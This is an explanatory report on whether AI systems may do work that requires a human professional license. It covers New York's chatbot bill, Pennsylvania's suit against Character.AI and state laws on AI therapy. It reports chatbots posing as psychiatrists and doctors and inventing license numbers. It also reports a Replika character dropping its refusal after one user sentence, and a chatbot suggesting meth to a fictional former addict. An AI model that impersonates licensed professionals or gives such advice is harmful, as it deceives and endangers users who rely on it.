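# Using Human Professional Licensing Thresholds to Decide What AI Systems May Do

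## What a professional license does and how it becomes a rule for AI

A professional license is government permission that a person must have to lawfully do a defined kind of work. American states license doctors, lawyers, engineers, pharmacists, electricians, real-estate brokers and many others. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, about 20 percent of the country's workers hold an active license, twice the share who belong to a union. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1889, in a case about West Virginia's license for physicians.

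Licensing laws assume that the worker is a human. Chatbots and other AI systems now give legal advice, discuss symptoms and draft documents, and some legislators have responded with a simple rule that an AI may not do anything a person would need a license to do. The rule is appealing because legislatures have already debated and listed the tasks that require a license. Whether it is a good rule depends on what a license does and how much of that still works when the worker is a program.

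### What the law reserves

Some laws allow only license holders to do the work, which is called practice protection. Others let anyone do the work but restrict who may use the professional title, which is called title protection. The National Governors Association uses this distinction in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) to sort the credentials that states issue. A license protects both the work and the title, while a state certificate protects only the title. Registration requires workers to join a list by giving the government a name, an address and a description of their services, but it does not require proof of training.

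A credential's name doesn't reliably show what kind of credential it is. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing facility, so the certificate is a license in the governors' terms. A registered nurse is also licensed, as the Minnesota House of Representatives notes. It is safer to look at what happens to someone who does the work without the credential.

In New York that person commits a crime. Doing licensed work without the license is called unauthorized practice, and the New York State Education Department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 4, Unauthorized Acts* lists it as a class E felony and the use of a protected title without permission as a class A misdemeanor. A prosecutor only has to prove a single act. The state can also impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and order restitution. Each license also has a scope of practice, the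 list of acts its holder may perform. Practicing a profession "beyond its authorized scope" is professional misconduct under *N.Y. Education Law Section 6509*, as published by Public.Law. British Columbia also distinguishes between names and work, with "reserved titles" and "reserved practices" (Professional Governance BC, 2023).

The difference between protecting a title and restricting a practice matters for AI. California has extended title protection to software. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9* prohibits terms in an AI product's advertising or functions that imply that a licensed human is providing the care. A company can comply by changing the labels. Pennsylvania went further in May 2026 without any new law on AI. Its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the developer of the chatbot service Character.AI, to restrain "the unlawful practice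 of medicine and surgery" in a *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed by the Pennsylvania Department of State. A state investigator had told Emilie, a chatbot described as a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), the replies included an offer to schedule a mental health assessment, a claim to be able to prescribe, and an invalid license number. The invented license number is a false claim to a title, but the offer of an assessment is closer to practice. A law that covers only titles would still allow that offer once the company had deleted the word "doctor".

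### Five functions in one credential

Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets a profession exclude outsiders and the profession, in return, acts as gatekeeper for a body of practical expertise. A license serves at least five functions in this bargain: it screens for skill, binds the holder to duties, identifies someone to discipline or sue, controls access to dangerous goods, and limits competition. Software could perform some of these functions more easily than others.

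A licensing exam tests only a sample of what a professional does, and examiners can rely on years of supervised training to cover the rest. A program can take the exam, which makes screening look like the easiest function to carry over to AI, but the exam alone would leave much of the work untested. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, an audit at the University of California, Berkeley, by Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), four attorneys reviewed transcripts of chatbots answering people with legal problems and found that the chatbots did not ask for facts that a sound analysis needs. For instance, chatbots failed to ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones. A useful screen for software would therefore have to test the whole task, and test it again when the developer changes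 the model. A New York license, by contrast, is valid "during the life of the holder" unless the authorities revoke, annul or suspend it, according to the New York State Education Department.

The duties that come with a professional license carry over to AI only in part. Lawyers owe their clients competence, loyalty, confidentiality and communication, and developers can train a system to behave in keeping with some of these. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems that follow the legal rules that would apply "as if such systems were human actors". But attorney-client privilege, which shields what a client tells a lawyer from third parties, is granted by law to that relationship, so developers cannot create it for a chatbot's users.

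Licensing also lets the state revoke a professional's right to practice and lets a client sue for malpractice. Escher and colleagues point out that a nonlawyer who gives bad advice is generally not liable for malpractice, because there is no attorney-client relationship to create the duty. With software, the obvious party to hold responsible is the company. A regulator could withdraw its product, much as a board suspends a license, and a court could order it to pay damages. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) instead proposes a credential whose holder would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for any AI output that he or she signs. A human would then still answer for the work, though he or she may have produced none of it.

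Control over dangerous goods is perhaps the licensing function that AI affects least. A pharmacist dispenses a restricted drug because a licensed prescriber ordered it, and can refuse an order that didn't come from one. This check happens at the pharmacy, so it works regardless of what a chatbot has told the patient.

Applying a licensing rule to AI can limit competition even if nobody designs it to, because a rule that shuts out software shuts out a cheap rival. Escher and colleagues report that lawyers file complaints about unauthorized practice of law more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials know of few cases of serious consumer injury in a given year. In medicine, the economics blog Conversable Economist cites figures showing that American MD programs had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, and that the country has 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people,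 compared with an average of 3.8 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its author thinks some regulation of doctors is justified, but that doctors have also used it to restrict supply. Economists still dispute how much licensing improves quality, and a profession can support a rule to protect its fees even when legislators sincerely support it to protect patients.

### The counterfactual-human test

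The counterfactual-human test is the rule that an AI is restricted from an act if a human would need a license to do it. Applying the test means imagining that an unlicensed person had done what the system did, such as giving advice, making a diagnosis or drafting a contract, for the same client in the same state. If that would be unauthorized practice, the restriction applies. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) uses this test for mental health care, covering services that would count as professional practice "if provided by a natural person", and a 2026 bill in the Mississippi Legislature repeats the formula.

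"Restricted" can mean three things that differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to halve the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and answering would count as practicing medicine. Under a ban, the company breaks the law if it lets the chatbot answer, even correctly. Under licensed sign-off, the chatbot's answer is lawful once a licensed physician reviews it, approves it and takes responsibility for it. Under liability for harm, the chatbot may answer on its own, and the company pays if the advice injures the user.

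The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4927*, a bill introduced in spring 2026, resembles a sign-off requirement but is stricter. It would let an AI provide a professional service to a consumer only if a credentialed person, or someone representing a credentialed business, operates the model while it provides the service. Checking the output afterward would not be enough. The bill leaves professionals free to use AI as a tool.

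Of the three, liability restricts useful services the least, because a company confident in its product can keep offering it. It is also the weakest protection when money cannot undo the damage. An immigrant who misses a deadline in removal proceedings because of a chatbot's advice may win a lawsuit and still be deported. Liability works poorly for small losses too, since few people will sue over them.

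Legislators also have to choose how many professions to cover. As introduced, the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640* (2026) covered every service that requires a professional license and let AI provide such a service only if a licensed professional delivered it. By March, the state senate had narrowed the paragraph on AI to mental health services in the amended *Senate Bill 640-FN* (2026).

Every version of the test, however strong or broad, depends on how closely licensed work matches dangerous work. The test can be over-inclusive, restricting harmless acts, and under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives an example of over-inclusion. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators, reasoning that their maps and models amounted to surveying, which requires a license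 there.

| Act by an AI system | Would a human need a license? | Under the test | Fit with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a drug dose for a patient with kidney failure | Yes | Restricted | Good |
| Making a measured map from drone photographs, to track progress on a building site | Yes, in North Carolina | Restricted | Over-inclusive |
| Searching thousands of companies' software for ways to break in | No | Unrestricted | Under-inclusive |
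| Proofreading a letter | No | Unrestricted | Good |

Other laws may of course reach the third row, computer-crime statutes above all. The licensing test does not.

Part of the mismatch arises because legislatures drew these lines with human workers in mind. Under Nebraska's criteria, which the National Governors Association quotes, a license is most appropriate when the work could do the public enough harm, practitioners are too independent for close supervision, the state can clearly define the scope of practice, and the acts are not mostly things the general public does anyway. To supervise software, a company can log every conversation and have someone read a sample, which is hard to do with a therapist alone with a client. But the potential for harm is greater with software, because a single faulty model can give the same bad answer to everyone who asks.

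### A hurdle for a person, a prohibition for a program

State licensing is open to people who can meet the requirements, but not to software. Getting a license takes an average of 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees, according to R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), though medicine takes far longer. The New York State Senate's *Requirements for a professional license* lists what a physician needs: a medical degree, experience, a passed examination, an age of at least 21, citizenship or a qualifying immigration status, and good moral character. An AI might pass the exam, but it has no age or immigration status, and it is hard to see how the state would judge its character. Vermont's definition of a license, in Justia's *2020 Vermont Statutes* (2020), begins with the words "individual, nontransferable".

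A requirement that a person can meet therefore amounts to a ban for a program. The counterfactual-human test treats people and programs equally under some laws, but not under licensing laws. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, says the definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". No license permits murder, so the same rule applies to the human and the machine. Most of the rules that Kolt and colleagues have in mind also govern conduct, such as the rule against fraudulent claims in marketing, and a well-built system can obey them. A licensing law restricts who may act at all, so a system cannot satisfy it by performing well.

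Someone who values a license mainly because it supplies an accountable person will see the exclusion of AI as intended. In many roles, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), "a human must own the decision and bear the consequences", even where AI has done the analysis. That is a serious reason to keep people in some jobs, but it supports licensed sign-off better than a ban, because sign-off supplies the accountable person and still allows the software to be used. Sign-off is a costlier requirement than the one a person faces, since a doctor qualifies once, whereas a company relying on sign-off pays for professional time on every case.

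How much a prohibition on AI harms the public depends on whether users would otherwise have had a professional, an unlicensed helper or no help. The obstacle to licensing software is how the statutes define an applicant, and a legislature could change that definition. It could also create a different permission for software, tied to a particular task and to evidence of performance.

Even then, many jobs would stay closed to AI. Rinehart describes five kinds of legal role that privilege humans, and licenses, which determine who may act, are only the first. He considers them the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot independently qualify. Other laws require people to be present, such as the two crew members on American freight trains. Some let automation recommend but leave the decision to a human, such as the doctor who makes the final diagnosis after an AI has summarized the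 evidence. Others require a person at the controls, even one with little to do in ordinary operation, which is why commercial aircraft fly with a pilot and copilot. The last kind assigns responsibility to people, such as the corporate officers who certify regulatory filings and the broker-dealers who supervise trading algorithms.

States keep adding rules of these kinds. By Rinehart's count, seven states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement, and Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. Custom is also a barrier, because audiences expect a human in some roles whether or not a statute requires one. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* gives the examples of a teacher leading a class discussion and a chief executive presenting earnings to shareholders.

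## New York's bill on chatbots and licensed professions

New York's Senate Bill S7263 began in April 2025 as a broad version of the counterfactual-human test. By the end of May 2026 it had become a ban on chatbots that pose as license holders. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill, and Assembly Member Zaccaro sponsors its companion, A6545. Neither house had passed it by early September 2026. Comparing the two versions is still useful because legislators in other states face the same choice of whether to restrict what a chatbot does or what it claims to be.

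### What changed between the two texts

The original text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from permitting it to give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. For most professions, the relevant crimes were unlicensed practice and title misuse under the Education Law. For lawyers, the bill relied on Article 15 of the Judiciary Law. The Senate's amended version kept the comparison with a natural person but applied it only to impersonation.

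| Clause | Original text (April 2025) | Amended text (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, including government entities | The same, but without government entities and with affiliates and beneficial owners added |
| What they may not permit | Any substantive response, information, advice or action that would be unauthorized practice if a person did it | Impersonating a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be unauthorized practice if a person did it |
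| State of mind | None stated | They must "knowingly" permit it |
| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | Required, but no defense | Required, but no defense |
| Users who get around safeguards | No provision | The operator is not liable |
| Who can sue | Users, for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was willful | The attorney general, for a court order and up to $15,000 a day |
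| Developers that license their technology to others | Exempt | Exempt |

The first version of the companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), was even broader. It also prohibited "any medical or psychological advice", with no comparison to what an unlicensed person may say. A chatbot could not have told a user with a cold to rest and drink water, though anyone may say this to a friend. By May 2026 the Assembly had a draft that covered only impersonation, but it lacked the word "knowingly" and the excuse for circumvention. The next print added both and matches the Senate's.

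The word "knowingly" could be a large concession to operators. The amended bill deems them to know that a chatbot cannot lawfully practice a profession, so a company could not claim to have misunderstood the licensing laws. But the company could still say it did not know what a particular character was telling people. Users of Character.AI have created more than eighteen million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State, and a company with that many could plausibly claim that it had never heard of one of them. That claim would be much weaker after a complaint, and the bill would have the attorney general run a website to collect complaints.

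### Three replies under both texts

Suppose a tenant pastes an eviction notice into a chatbot and asks whether it is valid, and the chatbot replies that it is invalid because the landlord gave too little time. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, notes in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that section 478 of the Judiciary Law prohibits people not admitted as attorneys from furnishing counsel or rendering legal services. Applying the law to this tenant's notice looks a lot like furnishing counsel, so the bill's original text would probably have covered the reply even if it was correct.

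The remedy was narrower than the prohibition, however, because users could recover only actual damages. A tenant who lost an apartment by relying on a wrong answer could have sued, but one who relied on a correct answer and kept the apartment would have had nothing to claim. Under the amended text, neither tenant has a claim, and the attorney general has one only if the chatbot presented itself as a lawyer.

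The second user asks whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking them together raises the risk of bleeding, and a friend who knows this may say so without practicing medicine. The original text would probably have allowed the chatbot to say so too, although the information is plainly "substantive." If the user then says she takes both and asks what to do, and the chatbot tells her to stop the warfarin, it has moved from stating a fact about drugs to advising on her treatment. Under the original text, a company would have had to catch that shift during the chat. The amended text covers neither reply, although stopping warfarin without a doctor's advice can be dangerous.

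The third reply comes from a character that claims to be a psychiatrist and gives a license number. Both texts prohibit this, but enforcing the original would have required a lawsuit by someone who had suffered a loss, and a user who saw through the claim would have had no damages. Under the amended text, the attorney general can act before anyone is hurt. The company's most likely defense would be that a user had circumvented its terms of service or safeguards.

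The amended bill thus leaves most professional advice to other law, which plaintiffs are already trying to use. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

### The case for restriction by default

The original text reflected the view that AI should not do licensed work unless the law specifically allows it, a stronger position than that of the amended text. The simplest argument for this view is equal treatment. Gonzalez (2026) writes in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a person who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes someone sick commits a crime, and that "the same standard should apply" to a chatbot that invents a license.

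The legal scholar Claudia Haupt makes a fuller version of this argument in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, in the McGill Law Journal. Clients and patients cannot judge professional advice for themselves, so the law subjects advisers to licensing, duties of loyalty and care, and malpractice liability. A patient has the same interest in accurate advice whether it comes from a person or a program. Haupt therefore proposes starting from the existing rules. She quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who would hold the maker of a diagnostic device to the standards "we would impose on the physician it is replacing".

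Gonzalez's example involves a lie, but the bill's original text did not require one. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that the bill covered products that never claimed a credential and told every user that they were AI. Gonzalez said the bill would let chatbots give general information and advice as long as they did not present themselves as licensed, but the original text contained no such limit. That text fit better with the supporters' stated purpose, quoted in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), that professional advice should be given "only by human professionals".

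Haupt considers a professional's own license sufficient while that professional supervises the AI. Where the AI advises without supervision, Haupt thinks "the system itself ought to be subject to advance licensing". Software could pass such a screening, and it could also meet Pasquale's equal standard of care. Equal treatment is therefore a good argument for a software permit or malpractice-style liability, but a weaker one for a rule that excludes software however well it performs.

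Roberts objects to comparing chatbots with people. Section 478 applies to "any natural person", and the bill would have made courts ask whether a chatbot's output would violate it if the chatbot were one. He calls this a legal fiction and wants legislators to regulate AI "on their own terms". This objection seems overstated, since courts often reason about hypothetical people, such as the reasonable driver in a negligence case. His criticism of the bill's undefined terms is stronger. The original text did not define "substantive" or explain what it means to "permit" a reply, so a company could not tell whether it was liable for every output or only for those it had carelessly failed to prevent.

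A second argument for the default is that licensing statutes already list risky tasks, and courts have interpreted much of that list. Haupt cites the judge and scholar Richard Posner for the underlying principle that government should control entry to a profession when its members can do society serious harm.

New York's bill lists thirteen articles of the Education Law and the practice of law, and the possible harms vary widely across these fields. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which gives the views of its committee on AI, backed the original bill but criticized it for grouping land surveying and architecture with fields where a mistake threatens someone's health or constitutional rights. The committee wanted legislators to address one profession at a time, starting with the higher-risk fields, as Nevada and Illinois had begun to do with mental health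 care. The sponsors kept the whole list, but its breadth matters less now that the bill covers only impersonation, because falsely claiming a surveyor's license deceives a customer just as falsely claiming a medical license does. The committee's distinctions would matter much more in a rule about advice.

The third argument is that exempting AI would reward businesses for removing the people whom the state can discipline. A clinic that replaced its psychologists with a chatbot would save their salaries and also escape the licensing board. Yolin sees the bill as extending New York's restrictions on the corporate practice of professions, which limit how far ordinary companies can sell professional services.

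This argument is strong where a license holder would otherwise have done the work, but many people who ask a chatbot about an eviction notice have no lawyer. Without the chatbot, they would use a search engine, ask a friend or get no help. Roberts expects the loss of legal features to fall hardest on people who represent themselves in court. The bill's original text also covered professionals who use AI as a tool. The Business Council cited a physician whose software drafts clinical notes and an attorney who uses AI to analyze case law. It asked for an exemption for tools that license holders use or directly supervise, which would have answered this objection while keeping the rest of the bill.

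The last argument is about who should bear the burden of proof. A company knows how it tested its chatbot and can afford to test it more, while a user often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, makes a similar point in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), an article for the news organization Spotlight PA. She co-authored a study in which physicians judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76 percent of the time, and she says the models' error rate is more than double an average physician's. She notes that doctors who use AI can draw on their training to catch its mistakes, while patients cannot. Newer models may do better than those in the study, but under a default restriction the seller would have to show that they do.

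The original bill gave sellers no way to show that their chatbots were accurate enough to be exempt. It named no agency to receive test results and set no level of accuracy that would lift the restriction. A company with an excellent product would have faced the same prohibition as one with a poor product, and its only advantage would have been fewer injured users to compensate. The Business Council called this strict liability for honest conduct and proposed a safe harbor for chatbots that identify themselves as AI, claim no license and refer users to a professional for definitive advice. The safe harbor would protect companies that label their chatbots honestly, but it would not help users whom those chatbots had badly misinformed.

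The bill could also make the wrong company responsible. A clinic that rents a model would be responsible for what its chatbot tells patients, while the developer, which trained the model and can change it, is exempt under both texts. OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, which it operates itself, but exempt when another company builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model. Roberts therefore overstates the exemption by describing it as covering ChatGPT.

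Any rule against advice must also comply with the First Amendment, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage of a wrongful-death suit. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a ruling on the question. Haupt would apply the rules for human professionals, which allow licensing and do not protect bad advice from malpractice claims. But in Haupt's view, the state should not treat accurate advice differently because the speaker is not human. That reasoning would make the bill's original text hard to defend where it prohibited correct answers. A ban on false claims to a license is easier to defend because it punishes deception.

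### Chatbots that pose as doctors in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies concerns the kind of conduct that New York's amended bill prohibits. The chatbot "Emilie" gave a Pennsylvania investigator an invalid license number and claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and practiced for seven years. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

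The state argues that the company itself practices medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor. According to the law firm Dechert, the defense is that the characters are fictional, a disclaimer accompanies every chat, and a user who knows that a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That defense would be stronger against a user seeking damages than against the medical board, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board ask a court to stop unlawful practice without showing that the practice injured anyone.

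Spotlight PA checked whether the problem extends beyond one company. Its reporter chose or wrote a doctor character on each of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania license number when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

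The test shows that developers can prevent chatbots from claiming credentials, but not how often ordinary users encounter such claims, because it was small and the reporter asked for credentials. A ban on impersonation would therefore require little change to general-purpose chatbots and mainly affect role-playing services. Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model invents a license number as it would any other detail that suits a role, and that it cannot check the medical board's registry. This explains the false number, but a company could still program a character to refuse requests for credentials.

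The Replika result shows why New York's excuse for circumvention matters. The reporter's Replika character first said that it could not give medical advice, but it supplied a license number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Replika could argue that the user had intentionally defeated a safeguard. The attorney general could reply that a safeguard that one sentence can defeat hardly counts as one. The bill sets no minimum quality for safeguards.

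Terms of service create a bigger gap. If a company's terms prohibit characters that claim to be doctors, a user who creates one has arguably circumvented them, and the bill does not require that the same user be the one deceived. A company might therefore escape liability even if thousands of other people consulted the character.

The amended bill also does not clearly cover a chatbot that claims a doctor has reviewed its answer. Such a chatbot invokes a professional's authority without claiming to be a professional. Roberts proposes instead a narrow law against false representation, which would prohibit this as well as false claims of licensure and misleading use of protected titles. California's title protection for AI, which extends to implied claims, also comes closer to covering it than the New York bill does.

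Pennsylvania may never get a ruling on its theory because Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company is looking for a buyer and will wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrives, according to its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general, including those of Pennsylvania and New York, notified the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with the states' safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that those concerns include chatbots posing as doctors.

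### Where the bill stands

The Senate's technology committee approved the original text unanimously, according to Mealey's *New York Bill Targets AIs Acting As Lawyers, Licensed Professionals* (2026), and the amended text replaced it on May 26, 2026. On June 5 the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee. The bill may still advance, since LegiScan's *NY S07263* records the same step in June 2025, after which the bill returned to the technology committee in January. On June 1 the Assembly moved its matching version to third reading, the stage before a floor vote. Dechert reported that the Senate passed the bill on May 26, but LegiScan lists only the amendment on that date and no later vote. If the bills do not pass by the end of the 2025–2026 session, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

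On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a companion chatbot talks to a child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). The law takes effect on January 1. Like the amended S7263, it relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, but it defines the prohibited conduct directly, without reference to what a human would need a license to do.

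Only an act of Congress or a federal rule with the force of law could override a state law of this kind. In October, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves. His warning may discourage legislators, but it does not override state law.

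## State laws that reserve therapy for licensed people

While New York's bill was narrowed to a ban on impersonation, other states applied licensing thresholds to a single field, mental health care. Nevada and Illinois passed their laws first, in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026. The Tennessee and Colorado laws mainly restrict what a company may claim about its chatbot, so *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) oversimplifies by counting all seven as bans.

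### Nevada and Illinois

Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 1, 2025, bars companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental or behavioral health care if a person provided it. Such care means diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders, as licensed providers typically do. The ban covers a program that takes users through a course of treatment for panic attacks, but probably not one that helps them plan a difficult talk with a boss.

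A separate clause bars a company from stating or implying that its system can provide professional care, or from calling it a therapist, a counselor or a doctor. The state can sue for up to $15,000 per violation of either clause.

Nevada also restricts license holders. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, records and session notes, but not in providing care directly to a patient, and a therapist who breaks the rule faces professional discipline. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers, but the state's education department must write a policy on how school staff may use AI in counseling. The policy must include a method for examining the AI's "accuracy and efficacy," which is the act's only provision for evaluating how well an AI system works.

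The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806), in force since August 1, 2025, bars anyone from acting to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies with or without AI, so it doesn't depend on comparing an AI system to a human provider. Its definition of therapy is broader than Nevada's because it includes services to "improve" a person's mental health. An app that teaches breathing exercises, for example, is meant to improve mental health without treating any disorder. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm.

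The Illinois limits on therapists are looser than Nevada's in one respect, because a therapist may let AI draft a treatment plan and then review and approve it, which is a form of licensed sign-off. But the therapist may not let AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, make therapeutic decisions independently or "detect emotions or mental states." The ban on detection has no exception for human review. Software that flagged possible suicidal thinking in a session transcript would arguably be unlawful even if the therapist checked each flag and made every decision.

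Illinois gave two reasons for the law. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the licensing department, says that the law will protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers worked on the bill, which passed both chambers unanimously. States rarely say so openly that they want to limit competition. The danger to patients is still real, and the announcement cites a report that a chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. But evidence that an AI system performs well would address only the first reason.

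### The laws of 2026

The later laws differ in whether they restrict the service or the claim, and in how much they let professionals do with AI.

| State | In force | What a company may not do | What professionals may do with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 1, 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed to give professional care, or claim that it gives such care | Administrative tasks only |
| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | Provide, advertise or offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Administrative and supporting tasks, and treatment plans that they review and approve |
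| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | Provide, advertise or offer mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Use AI tools that meet federal health-privacy rules, if they review and approve the services |
| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Provide or advertise therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Use AI, but not for independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans |
| Tennessee | July 1, 2026 | Claim that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | No limits in this law |
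| Maine | July 2026 | Advertise or offer AI therapy that no licensed professional provides | Use AI, but not for therapeutic conversation with clients |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a therapist | Let AI converse with clients only while taking part live |

Rhode Island's and Maine's laws closely follow the Illinois model. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date for a separate law on companion chatbots, though some accounts give that date for Rhode Island's therapy law.

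The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is similar, but it counts peer support providers and psychotherapists without a license as mental health professionals. A company can therefore offer the services of an unlicensed human psychotherapist but not those of an AI. This rule depends on the provider being human, so the counterfactual-human test would not produce it. Vermont also lets injured users sue and allows professionals to prescribe or recommend software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized.

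Tennessee's law is purely a title-protection law. It is less than a page long, and LexBlog (2026) says its private right of action could have the most effect of any part. BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service, lists the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

Colorado's bill was at first closer to the Illinois model. In March 2026 it would have barred any entity from offering psychotherapy except through a regulated professional, according to BillTrack50. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), dropped that clause. It prohibits a company from implying that a therapist provides or endorses the chatbot's output, that the output is equivalent to a therapist's services, or that the user's data has the confidentiality of therapy. A chatbot that makes none of these claims can still hold a therapy conversation, so Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict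 AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) is wrong that Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots.

*Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* describes a Virginia bill modeled on the Illinois act and another that would forbid the state to license a therapy bot. The second bill would rule out licenses for future therapy bots, however capable they become.

### Who may give comfort without a license

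Illinois's ban exempts peer support, religious counseling, and self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy. The act defines the first two by who gives the help. Peer support comes from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, and religious counseling comes from clergy, pastoral counselors, or other religious leaders.

A woman who has recovered from alcoholism needs no license to tell a newcomer to call someone before the evening craving starts and to keep no alcohol in the house. A chatbot that gives the same advice has no lived experience, so the peer support exemption does not cover it. The company that offers it may therefore be providing a service to "improve" someone's behavioral health. An app that gives faith-based comfort has the same problem, because no religious leader is speaking.

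Under Nevada's wording, by contrast, advice from software is not professional care if the same advice from a peer would not be. Illinois is therefore stricter with software than the counterfactual-human test requires. One defense of this strictness is that peer support is valuable partly because the peer has been through the same problem, which a chatbot can only pretend to have done. That is a good reason to stop software from inventing a history of addiction, but a weaker reason to stop it from giving the same practical advice when it says plainly that it is software.

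The self-help exemption is the one that software might use. A workbook on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and test distressing thoughts, clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a chatbot that asks the workbook's questions and responds to the answers counts as "material." Representative Bob Morgan, who spoke in support of the law in the state's announcement, said relaxation and calming apps would remain available, but the act does not distinguish a calming app from a conversation about why the user cannot calm down.

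Colorado's list of exemptions is much longer. It covers journaling, coaching, mood monitoring, safety planning and other wellness tools, as long as they do not diagnose or treat disorders and they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. It also covers products that the FDA has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, on the same two conditions. The exemption therefore appears to leave out a product that the FDA has cleared to treat depression, even though such a product would have the best evidence behind it.

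### Why general chatbots largely escape

Many people discuss their mental health with ChatGPT or another general chatbot not sold as therapy. Many of the state laws do not cover these products, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday. Nevada's law does not cover them because of the phrase "specifically programmed." OpenAI built ChatGPT to answer all kinds of questions, so the company can argue that ChatGPT is not specifically programmed for therapy, even when a user spends an hour discussing a depressive episode with it.

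The Illinois text is more open to dispute, because a company can "provide" therapy without advertising it. OpenAI would probably reply that it provides a general service and that the user chose the subject. Maine's sponsors had a broader aim. According to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, the bill would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live therapists. A rule against offering therapy does little to achieve that, because a Maine resident can still open ChatGPT and describe a panic attack.

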